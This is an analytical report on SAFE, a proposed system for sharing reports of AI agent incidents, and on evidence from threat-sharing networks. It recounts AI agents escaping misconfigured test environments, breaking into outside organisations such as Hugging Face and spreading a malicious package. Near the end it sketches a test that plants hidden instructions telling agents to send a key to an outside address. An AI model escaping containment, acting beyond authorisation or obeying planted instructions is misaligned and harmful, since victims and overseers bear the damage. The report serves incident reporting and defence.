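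According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would require members to report any case in which an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. The draft includes the rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company would still have to report an event if its agent believed the target was a simulation. This is sensible because investigators still disagree about why AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

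The duty to report would have been less useful before that attack. OpenAI's alert of 27 June concerned an agent on the company's own research network, so whether OpenAI had to report it would have depended on the definition of a near miss. The agents' use of exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site in May seems reportable, but OpenAI may not have known about it at the time.

In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen, head of cyber defence at the security company Mitiga, argues that SAFE's scope should extend beyond harm to outsiders because most AI activity happens inside an organisation's own systems. He adds that an incident can be something the AI failed to do. His first point fits the June warning well. But if every internal mistake were reportable, SAFE would have to sort through many harmless events, as an analyst who reads every denial does.

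The deadlines below come from Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
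| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

All three sources give the four-day and 30-day limits. Four business days is reasonable for a behavioural pattern but not for a short-lived address. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems until Monday 13 July. If the four-day limit had run from that day, the first report would have been due on Friday 17 July, two days before other agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. Analysts would have had a weekend to connect the evidence and reach the right person at OpenAI.

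Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software that runs an agent is like an aircraft's flight recorder. A governance runtime such as AEGIS could supply some of this evidence, but a company using AEGIS would have to keep users' prompts separately.

TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories of evidence and warns that an event without this evidence may effectively not exist for SAFE. Small organisations with poor logs face this risk most. SAFE could reduce the risk by accepting incomplete reports and recording what is missing, because a subscriber might still recognise the pattern.

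### Who controls SAFE and who has joined

The draft calls for independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the proposal has no place for an international public institution, although SAFE would influence what counts as an AI incident everywhere.

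Accascina compares SAFE with the management of internet names and addresses. The US government set out its plans for private-sector management in 1998, but the system did not gain international legitimacy until 2016, and he thinks its founders should have planned for that legitimacy. He wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute lessons, without governments having a veto or access to confidential reports. He wants these bodies involved before the pilot because members will have settled on categories and working habits by the time it ends.

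The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its members include Microsoft, Adobe, Intel, Visa and Capital One. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Asked why OpenAI was not a member, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that the Linux Foundation had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to vet, but he did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

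Their absence matters because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents in the July incidents. Hugging Face is a member and could report what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues needed to assess motive. Companies that use the absent laboratories' models can still report how those models behave as agents, but may be unable to explain why.

The alliance's size is weak evidence that members will share their failures. Several have contributed software, including Uber's ADR, but releasing a tool is better publicity than reporting a theft. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced in October that the company was joining, describes shared code and documentation but not incident reports. Weatherford acknowledged that members would ask whether sharing was best for their own companies. Julien Soriano, a security executive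 at Nvidia, told Axios in August that there was "very little pushback", although nobody had to report anything at that stage.

SAFE still appears to be a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as the current request for comments, and Mitiga also describes it as a proposed framework. Neither source is dated, so SAFE may have advanced since they were published.

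### What the comparison with aviation leaves out

SAFE's sponsors take NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as their model. Accascina once used it after flying into restricted airspace. Another transmission had blocked part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. He reported the mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and received limited immunity in return.

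| | ASRS | SAFE as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which neither regulates pilots nor employs them | An exchange that its participants organise |
| Who reports | Mainly individuals | Mainly organisations |
| Protection of identity | NASA removes names | A design principle, with no working system yet |
| Protection from penalties | Limited, for inadvertent violations reported within ten days | None |

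TinyFish notes that ASRS does not protect crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. An AI reporting system with the same rules would therefore help a company whose agent tried a forbidden action and failed, but perhaps not one whose agent had already copied another company's data. A company is also harder to keep anonymous than a pilot. Very few organisations test whether AI models can build working attacks, so readers of a report about such a test could narrow its source to a handful of organisations even with the name removed.

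Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, raised another objection. Pilots know that an unreported mistake may come to light anyway, because air traffic controllers can see an aircraft where it should not be, but an AI company's mistake may be visible only in its own logs. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. Accascina accepted the point but said SAFE would at least provide a common record.

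Risk signals could provide some of the missing visibility. If a subscriber searches its own log and finds another organisation's agent, both it and the operator have evidence. This works only when an agent reaches an outside system, so SAFE would still depend on a company's honesty about near misses that stay inside the company.

### Lawsuits, competition law and privacy

TinyFish says that under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that someone suing a company could demand the evidence it had preserved for SAFE. In a US civil case, a promise of confidentiality between companies does not normally prevent a court from ordering one of them to hand over relevant records. Preserving evidence for SAFE adds more legal risk for near misses, whose logs the company might otherwise have routinely deleted, than for serious incidents, after which a company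 that expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence anyway.

Subscribers take a risk too. If the insurer receives the company's warning, ignores it and later loses a customer's data in the same way, the customer's lawyer can argue that the insurer knew of the danger. A publisher that wrongly accuses a tool server of theft may face a claim from the server's owner. The publisher can reduce that risk by reporting what its agents did and what it found in the log, without guessing at anyone's motive.

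Competition law limits what rivals may discuss, but members can describe an attack without disclosing prices, customers or product plans. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint decision by 20 companies to stop using a tool server would be riskier than sharing the evidence against it, so each member should make that decision alone.

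Privacy law restricts the evidence a publisher can send. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company needs a legal basis to pass on personal data from a prompt. The safest course is to send a redacted pattern first and keep the original log inside the company. SAFE's analysts could ask for more only if the pattern was not enough.

The main US protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of defeating a security control as well as technical traces.

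| Exposure | Protection when the Act applies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over sharing | Bars claims over sharing or receiving indicators as the Act allows | A claim over the original incident |
| Antitrust | Allows private companies to exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes | Agreements on prices or markets |
| Privacy | Allows sharing once the publisher removes personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat | Duties under other countries' laws |

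The Act fits the case of the stolen key well, because somebody attacked the company. It may not cover an agent that published an internal report by mistake, because it defines a threat in terms of an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its information. Lawyers could disagree about whether an agent's error qualifies. Near misses without an attacker, which SAFE hopes to collect, may therefore have the weakest protection.

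The Act has also become an unreliable basis for a permanent network. It lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that sends a signal after that date needs to check first that a further extension is in force.

SAFE cannot grant immunity itself. Members could agree by contract not to use one another's reports in lawsuits, but that agreement would not bind customers or regulators. Legislators could offer narrower protection than Flores feared. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, reports that hospitals prepare for a recognised safety organisation are privileged, but the original medical records are not. A similar rule for AI would let companies explain candidly what went wrong, because those explanations would be privileged, while victims could still obtain the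 agent logs through the courts.

### Other channels for AI warnings

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share threat information across critical infrastructure. A separate, private body launched under the same name in October 2025, so a company that wants to join "the AI-ISAC" should check which one it is dealing with. Banks and power companies would be natural users of the government's centre, but a retailer whose agents had found the same pattern might have no obvious way to join.

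In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with industry. Its checklists could help companies write warnings about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, but reporting is voluntary. Private discussion with officials became harder in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council that had hosted such meetings for critical infrastructure. The department planned to replace it with ANCHOR-CI.

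In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four laboratories missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance could therefore share information with one another through the Forum, but not with Hugging Face or the insurer. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups and could pass general lessons between them if the Forum's confidentiality rules allow it.

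The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires member states to let organisations exchange threat information voluntarily, including information about near misses. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to report certain serious incidents to regulators. The UK government set up a confidential exchange for cyber threats in 2013. A network for sharing risk signals about AI agents could use NIS2 or the British exchange as a starting point, though neither was a response to AI agents.

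### Confidential reports and public lessons

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite rules. A company is less likely to describe its mistake to a regulator that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems. SAFE would then collect lessons while regulators investigated harm. But the separation would do little to encourage companies to report mistakes if regulators could routinely obtain SAFE's reports.

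Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's co-founder, also wants SAFE to concentrate on learning. He argues in Mitiga's account that rules such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day deadline encourage companies to disclose as little as possible. SAFE's first report also has a four-day deadline. To avoid the same result, SAFE could accept a rough first report from engineers and let them correct it later without penalty.

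There is a good case for some publicity, even if learning is the only goal. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on 21 July, and Anthropic published an account of attacks by three of its models ten days later. Flores claims that Anthropic checked its logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. If he is right, a confidential report to a group that didn't include Anthropic would not have prompted that search. Publicity also helps customers, who can't avoid a dangerous product if only its supplier and the supplier's competitors know about the danger.

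Accascina's rule is to keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default. Exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The organisation involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it should not decide alone whether publication is safe. SAFE's 30-day report needs a rule like this because publication would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a company's lawyers could probably cite one of these constraints in almost any incident.

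In the case of the stolen keys, SAFE could publish the order of the agent's actions and the log search that finds them, while keeping the names of the company, its supplier and its employee confidential. Whether to publish the AI model's name is a harder decision. Subscribers need it to decide which agents to check first, and customers would want it too, but the model's developer has a commercial reason to object. Under Accascina's rule, SAFE would correct the report if the developer showed that the fault lay in the company's own software, but the developer could not have the model's name removed merely because the report would hurt sales.

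## Measuring whether sharing improves defence

A network takes up its members' staff time and exposes them to legal risk, so they need to know whether it makes them safer. Suppose the company sends its warning about the stolen keys to the 19 other members of a network. A month later, the organisers can count 19 deliveries, but they can't tell from that count whether the warning prevented any member's keys from being stolen.

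### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to protection | Time from the first sighting anywhere in the network until a subscriber has a working defence | It looks too short if it leaves out subscribers that never act |
| Share new to subscribers | Signals about something the subscriber neither knew nor blocked, divided by signals received | A false signal also counts as new |
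| False-alarm rate | Harmless sessions that match, divided by all harmless sessions searched | Most matches can be harmless even if the rate is low |
| Share acted on | Signals that led to a search, rule or block, divided by signals received | Subscribers may act on useless signals |
| Harm avoided | Estimated losses without the network, minus actual losses | Nobody can observe losses without the network |

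If six of ten subscribers add a rule within two days and the other four never do, the average delay among the six is misleading because it excludes the four. Reporting that 60% of subscribers had protection within two days would be more honest.

The company's own search wrongly matched eight ordinary sessions. These were only 0.2% of all ordinary sessions but 73% of the search's 11 matches, so a network should report both percentages.

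Harm avoided is the most important measure, but a network can assess the other four within months. Good results on those four don't guarantee that the network prevents any harm, because attackers may have already abandoned the techniques it warns about.

### Why counting signals shows little

AEGIS's goal of a million events a month doesn't measure how many of them will help anyone. A network could send 10,000 signals in a month and have subscribers act on only ten, if they already knew about 95% of the signals and acted on one in fifty of the rest. A second network that sent 40 signals, 20 of which subscribers acted on, would be twice as useful.

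A count of warnings is also easy to inflate. A publisher can split one warning into five, and AEGIS's decay formula gives publishers a reason to send warnings even when they have nothing useful to report. A higher count could mean more attacks, better detection or more trivial warnings.

### A timing model

Suppose an attacker uses the same technique on all 20 members, one member a day. The first victim takes three days to detect the attack and one day to publish a signal, and subscribers take two days to adopt a defence. By the time the defence is ready, six days after the first attack, the attacker has reached six members, so the signal can protect the other 14. If only half of them act on it, it protects seven.

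In general:

members protected = a × (N − T/g)

Here N is the number of members, T is the total delay, g is the interval between attacks and a is the share of members that act. T/g is rounded up to a whole number, and the result can't fall below zero.

If the attacker moves to a new member every hour, the last attack comes 19 hours after the first. The defence is ready 125 hours after the last attack, too late to protect any member.

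The following table gives the number of members a signal can protect if everyone acts on it.

| Total delay | Attacks one day apart | One hour apart | One minute apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 19 | 19 | 15 |

How quickly a signal must arrive depends on the time between attacks. An hour's delay is too long if attacks come a minute apart. If they come a day apart, cutting the delay from a day to five minutes protects no one else, because the signal already reaches everyone except the first victim in time.

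The model assumes that the first victim notices the attack. If each victim has a one-in-ten chance of noticing, several attacks will usually pass before anyone starts to write a signal. With daily attacks and the same six-day delay, the expected number of members protected falls from 14 to about seven, which is about the same reduction as if half the subscribers ignored the signal.

It also assumes that each attack does harm immediately, which makes the hourly case look worse than it may be. Suppose an attacker needs two days inside each member's systems before stealing anything. With hourly attacks and a total delay of 60 hours, the signal would arrive too late to keep the attacker out of any member's systems, but in time to prevent the theft at eight members.

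Some attacks leave no time to warn other targets before they are attacked too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations simultaneously. AI agents did 80–90% of the work. A signal from one victim could not have kept the attackers from starting on the others, but it might have helped the others detect the attack sooner.

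### What the model implies for automation

Faster delivery alone achieves little if the other stages remain slow. If the first victim published its signal instantly instead of taking a day, the total delay would fall from six days to five, and the signal would protect 15 members instead of 14. Detection takes up half of the six-day delay in this example, so it is a better place to start.

To protect half the members from hourly attacks, the network would have to complete all three stages within ten hours. People could sometimes manage that, but probably not if the first attack came on a Friday night. If the attacks were one minute apart, the limit would be ten minutes, and software would have to do nearly everything.

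Automation also spreads mistakes faster. About half of ADR's alerts at Uber were false alarms, and automatic publication would have sent them all to other companies. Before automating a response, the insurer therefore has to multiply the chance that the signal is correct by the chance that the attack will reach its own agents. If the first is 50% and the second is 2%, the combined probability is 1%.

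In the licence server example, holding calls for review was worthwhile above a probability of 2%. With the same figures, an automatic hold would not be justified here, but an automatic log search would be, because its threshold was much lower. If the attack had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the insurer, the combined probability would be 5%, and an automatic hold would also be worthwhile.

Searches and short holds are the best steps to automate because subscribers can easily reverse them. A person can then decide whether to block permanently.

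### Studies of threat feeds

Cybersecurity companies have exchanged indicators for years, often through threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of addresses, files or domains that attackers use. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds included public lists, paid services and Facebook's exchange for companies.

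To measure coverage, the researchers needed a fuller record of attacks than any feed could supply. They used a network telescope, which monitors more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic comes from scanners looking for computers to attack.

Over three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine feeds that listed scanners together contained less than 2% of these addresses. They included only about 10% of even the scanners that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most of these feeds listed addresses with a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first recorded them.

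Nobody had a complete list of harmless addresses, so the researchers tested accuracy by looking for entries that clearly did not belong. They found that 33 of the 47 feeds contained addresses that no traffic could have reached at the time. They also found addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, in 21 feeds. A company that automatically blocked every address in one of those feeds could have cut its staff off from services they used every day.

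Larger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate. Most indicators appeared in only one feed: 73% of scanning addresses, 88% of addresses that had tried to guess passwords, and over 97% in the other categories. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

It is difficult to tell whether an indicator that appears in only one feed is a discovery or a mistake. About half the files in the largest hash feed, from Facebook's exchange, were in the records of VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus scanners, but no scanner had flagged them. Li, Dunn and colleagues suggest that Facebook may face threats that most VirusTotal users do not. A network that counted every such file as new information would risk rewarding its least accurate publishers.

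Expensive feeds have similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined the products of two leading vendors, which charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences normally prevent customers from giving such data to researchers, so one member of the team analysed it while working as an intern at a customer.

Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors reported the same indicator, the second did so about a month after the first. The researchers treated indicators as valid for 360 days, which made overlaps easier to find, so a stricter test might have found fewer.

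These results are a problem for any network that waits for corroboration. If two publishers rarely report the same address, a subscriber that requires two reports will ignore nearly all the addresses reported. The second report may also come too late. In the timing model with daily attacks, a signal held for a month until it was confirmed would protect nobody.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations bought threat intelligence. The interviewees cared less about gaps in coverage than about saving analysts' time, and they preferred small, selective feeds. They mostly judged feeds informally rather than by measures such as coverage or delay. Fourteen people can't represent the whole industry, but their answers suggest that subscribers may act most often on the signals that are easiest to use. If so, the share of signals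 that subscribers act on would reflect how easy the signals are to use as much as how well they protect subscribers.

### A large volunteer network

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition may be the closest precedent for an open network. Security specialists created it in March 2020 to counter attacks that exploited the pandemic, and it published a free blocklist of dangerous domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition openly as researchers, and *Helping hands* (2022) reports their measurements of how the blocklist performed.

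The coalition had more than 4,000 members, but only 47 contributed indicators to its main group for sharing them. Ten people made 90% of those contributions. Just 5.14% of the domains they submitted reached the blocklist, where security companies supplied most of the entries.

The coalition's quality check caused much of this loss. The organisers first reviewed domains manually, then had software approve any domain that at least ten scanners on VirusTotal had flagged. Domains with fewer than four flags were dropped, and volunteers were supposed to examine those in between. The rule kept mistakes low, but defenders probably already know about a domain that ten scanners have flagged.

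Other defenders had already acted against 58.4% of domains by the time they appeared on the blocklist. For domains related to COVID-19, the figure was only 25.1%, so the coalition was much more useful on its chosen subject. However, only 2.6% of the list's domains contained pandemic-related keywords. These figures suggest that only about 19 of every 1,000 listed domains were related to the pandemic and had not already been acted against by other defenders.

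Bouwman and colleagues also visited 250 newly listed domains and compared them with 250 from a list by the company DomainTools.

| | Coalition's list | DomainTools' list |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-related abuse | 2% | 6% |
| Legitimate sites listed by mistake | 1% | 13% |

DomainTools found three times as much of the relevant abuse as the coalition but listed many more harmless sites, including one for a Wuhan company that sold welding hardware. An analyst who checks each match might prefer the DomainTools list, while a company that blocks automatically would want the coalition's.

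By May 2020, computers at more than 60,000 addresses had downloaded the blocklist, according to the coalition. This figure is more informative than the number of domains, but some of those who downloaded the list may not have used it. The study's evidence of benefit is that many domains appeared on the list before other defenders acted, which gave the list's users a chance to protect themselves. Measuring how many did so, and how much harm they avoided, would require evidence from inside their systems.

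A network that shares risk signals should vet them without requiring other organisations to have already seen the threat. An analyst at the publisher can read the sessions, or a subscriber can test the pattern on its own logs. The coalition later introduced a tool that let members assess submissions themselves, but most of the coalition's activity had ended by then.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

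The US government runs a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which lets companies and public bodies send each other machine-readable indicators in real time. In *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says the service helps protect participants and ultimately reduces attacks, but it gives no figures for either benefit. The agency also plans features to help participants find the most relevant indicators, which suggests that sorting them is still a burden.

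In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit of AIS. The Record reports that the number of participants fell by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA attributed the drop in indicators partly to a federal partner that had stopped sharing.

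These figures show that AIS struggled to keep its contributors, but they don't measure how much protection anyone lost. A large drop in volume could have done little harm if the departing partner had mostly sent indicators that subscribers already blocked, whereas losing a few early warnings could have mattered more than losing thousands of old addresses. A network should therefore report how many useful signals each publisher supplies and what would remain if its largest publisher left.

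A follow-up audit of 2023 and 2024 found that CISA had met the information-sharing law's requirements but had not finalised its plans for AIS, according to HSToday's *OIG*. AIS had been running for nine years, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) made only one recommendation, that CISA decide whether to keep it beyond 30 September 2025. A new network could avoid this uncertainty by deciding in advance what results would justify its costs.

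### The CISSAN trials

Newer research has tested networks that also respond automatically. CISSAN (2026), a European project coordinated by the University of Jyväskylä, demonstrated one on a laboratory platform that represented public transport, electricity grids and tunnel construction. Devices checked one another's behaviour and assigned trust scores. When a device's overall score fell below a limit, the platform isolated it, moved its work to another device and wrote a report in STIX.

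In one part of the demonstration, the team unplugged a device to simulate a failure. The platform checks each device every 15 seconds and declares it offline after five missed checks, so it takes about 75 seconds to detect the failure. That is quick, but an unplugged device is much easier to detect than an agent that keeps working while it leaks data.

The demonstration showed that the components could work together. CISSAN concludes that organisations could use such a system to significantly reduce the cost of large attacks, but it reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or estimate of harm avoided. The team also did not compare the system with the same devices working alone, the most direct test of whether sharing helped.

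Its problems are more useful for designing an agent network. All the devices shared one trust limit, but sensors in a tunnel naturally vary more than equipment that controls a power grid, so some healthy devices came closer to isolation than others. A network of companies would face the same difficulty if it applied one limit to every kind of agent. Brief connection problems could also resemble an attack or a failure.

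The CISSAN project also tried checks designed for tunnel sensors on data from other sectors. According to *Collective intelligence algorithms for secure device communication and enhancing overall network security* (2026), they performed less well on grid voltages and vehicle locations. The tunnel sensors had neighbours with similar readings for comparison, which the other data lacked. This supports sending subscribers patterns they can adapt instead of finished detectors.

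CISSAN considered sending a report for every anomaly but decided to send one only when the platform isolated a device, which reduces noise. However, a trust score can fall gradually, and in the timing model each day spent waiting for it to reach the limit leaves one more member unprotected. The project could have measured this trade-off in its own demonstration by recording how many more devices an attacker reached under each rule.

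### What carries over to agents

| Finding from cybersecurity | Whether it is likely to hold for agents |
|---|---|
| A few contributors supply most indicators | Yes, because few organisations have both detailed agent logs and analysts to read them |
| Different sources rarely report the same indicator | Yes for addresses, but probably less so for misbehaviour caused by a widely used model |
| Strict vetting removes new information | Yes, if it requires others to have seen the threat first |
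| Feeds cover under 2% of scanners | The figure won't transfer, because agent incidents are much rarer than internet scans |
| Shared addresses arrive days late | Possibly, and the delay will matter more if agents attack faster |

There is also little direct evidence on whether sharing reduces harm, even in cybersecurity. Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about six million pieces of STIX data to assess their volume, timeliness, coverage and quality. They note that few studies have examined how well shared data mitigates attacks. Li, Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how companies used the feeds. A network for agents would therefore have to produce its own evidence rather than rely on the record of older exchanges.

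A scheme for sharing signals about AI agents would first need something like the telescope to count what its publishers missed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent honeypots, decoy systems designed to attract autonomous attackers. The organisers could compare the attacks on these decoys with the signals members sent. But a honeypot would not detect a company's own agent publishing an internal report by mistake.

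For such cases, the organisers could plant harmless incidents. With permission from senior managers at five members, they could give each member's installing agent a page with hidden instructions to send a worthless key to an address the organisers controlled. Because they would know which agents had sent the key, they could count how many of these thefts the members detected, how long each stage took and how many subscribers recognised the pattern. Analysts shouldn't know about the test in advance, or they would probably look harder than usual.

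Measuring the harm avoided requires comparing members that received a signal with similar members that did not. For less serious threats, the organisers could send each signal to a random half of subscribers immediately and to the rest two weeks later. They shouldn't delay a warning that could prevent serious harm.

Even this experiment would take a long time in a small network. Suppose the attack behind each signal reaches 5% of unprotected members during those two weeks, and an early signal halves that. With ten members in each group, each attack would cause an average of 0.5 incidents in the delayed group and 0.25 in the early one. If the incidents were independent, the organisers would need about 90 signals for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With two suitable signals a month, that would take nearly four years. Several networks could shorten the wait by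 running the same experiment and combining their results.

### Could a warning have prevented the 2026 test incidents? (inference)

In 2026, tests of AI agents' hacking skills at both OpenAI and Anthropic led to break-ins at other organisations. Two co-founders of the company AIUC write in SC Media that Anthropic's agents escaped a testing environment and reached systems at three organisations, including a production database. One agent also created a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

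Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. It reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learnt of it |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's misconfigured tests | April | 30 July |
| OpenAI staff find forbidden internet access during a test | Late May | 26 August |
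| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |

If one of Anthropic's breaches took place in April, at least ten weeks passed before the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. That would have been ample time for a signal, even with the six-day delay in the timing model. If Anthropic had taken a month to find the breach, OpenAI would still have had about six weeks to respond.

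But Anthropic could only warn others about breaches it had noticed. If Flores is right that the company checked its logs only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, it discovered its breaches too late to help Hugging Face, however quickly it shared them. Searching the logs earlier might have helped.

OpenAI also might not have acted on a warning. Its staff already knew in May that agents had gained forbidden internet access, and in June they advised that the test could continue. They would have learned little from a signal that agents can escape a test environment, but a report that escaped agents had broken into three real organisations would have been much more persuasive and might have changed their advice in June.

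A warning from OpenAI in late May could have helped Anthropic in turn. The signal could have included a simple check, such as trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic might then have found the misconfiguration and prevented any breaches that came after the warning. The warning would have come too late to prevent breaches in April, but Anthropic might have discovered them up to two months earlier.

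Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so they did not need a new network for this. They also had to notice that a test had gone wrong and recognise that another laboratory might have the same problem, which was harder.

The malicious package is a better case for a wider network, because organisations other than the laboratories were also at risk. Any organisation could have searched for its exact name and hash. If the 15 systems ran it over several days, an early signal could have protected the later ones. From the time of each installation, Anthropic could calculate how many systems a warning would have protected for each possible delay.

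If several laboratories used the same testing contractor and the same faulty configuration, the contractor could protect them all with one correction, without waiting for each to act on a signal. But sharing a contractor would also expose them all to the fault at once, so the contractor would need to check every customer's past tests as soon as it found the first breach.
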